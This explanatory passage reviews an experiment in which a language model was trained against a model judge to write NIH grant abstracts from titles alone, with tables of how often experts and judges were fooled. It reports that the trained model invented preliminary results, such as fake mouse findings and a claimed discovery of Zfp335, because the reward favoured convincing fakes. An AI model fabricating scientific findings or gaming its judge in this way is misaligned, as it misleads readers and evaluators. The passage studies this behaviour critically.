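In the last RAL experiment, a 32B policy received only the title of a research grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and had to write the abstract. It trained on about 20,000 real titles and abstracts, with a 235B judge. The evaluators received a title with one real and one generated abstract and had to identify the generated one. The human experts all had a PhD in a biomedical field or were studying for one. The table shows the fooling rate, where 50% means the evaluators couldn't tell the two apart.

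| Writer of the abstract | Human experts | Average of five model judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAL | 55% | 35% |
| The same model before training | 44% | At most 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |
| SFT on the same grants | Not tested | 4% |

The 95% confidence interval for RAL's 55% runs from 46% to 64%, so the experts did no better than guessing. But they were already close to guessing before training, and if the interval around the 44% is about as wide, the increase to 55% could be due to chance. The model judges' results are stronger evidence of a change, but these judges still identified the generated abstract about two times in three, so the abstracts contain patterns that the experts missed. A detector newly trained on the policy's abstracts might find more of these patterns, as one did with Gul and colleagues' user simulators,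 but the paper doesn't report such a test.

The researchers read some of the outputs and found that the arguments in the abstracts became more coherent. Later versions state a hypothesis, base it on preliminary findings, and propose experiments to rule out other explanations. This fits the idea that the judge relies on progressively deeper cues. However, the researchers read only a sample and didn't measure which cues the judge relied on at each stage.

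The policy invented the preliminary findings, because it had only a title to work from. For a title about nanomedicine for acute kidney injury, its abstract reports that the team's nanomedicine has already protected mice from kidney damage better than bardoxolone methyl, a leading experimental drug. For a title about finding proteins that could rejuvenate old blood stem cells, the real abstract proposes a search for them, while the policy's reports a result: "We uncovered Zfp335 as a critical regulator". Both of the policy's abstracts fooled all five model judges and most of the experts.

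The reward encourages the policy to invent preliminary results. Real applicants often mention such results, so an abstract that includes some looks more like a reference than one stating that there are none. The judge receives only the title and the text, so it can't check whether the experiment took place, whereas in the multiplication task it could in principle work out the correct answer from the question. More training or a larger judge would therefore only make the inventions more convincing. Some invention is unavoidable because the prompt asks for a plausible abstract and supplies no facts, but a policy trained this way could well invent results in other scientific writing too.

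The researchers used grants funded in fiscal year 2026 to reduce the chance that the models had already been trained on the texts. This safeguard is only partial, because NIH grants run for several years. The stem-cell project had the same title and essentially the same abstract in fiscal year 2022, according to NIH's *Discovery and manipulation of transcription factors to restore long term stem cell repopulation*. The policy's version doesn't copy the real abstract. However, a model judge that recognised the real one would easily tell the two apart, so the 35% may be slightly too low.

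As a next step, the paper proposes giving real results to both the policy and the judge. The judge could then penalise an abstract that contradicts those results, much as it can penalise a wrong product. It still couldn't check a claim that the results don't cover.
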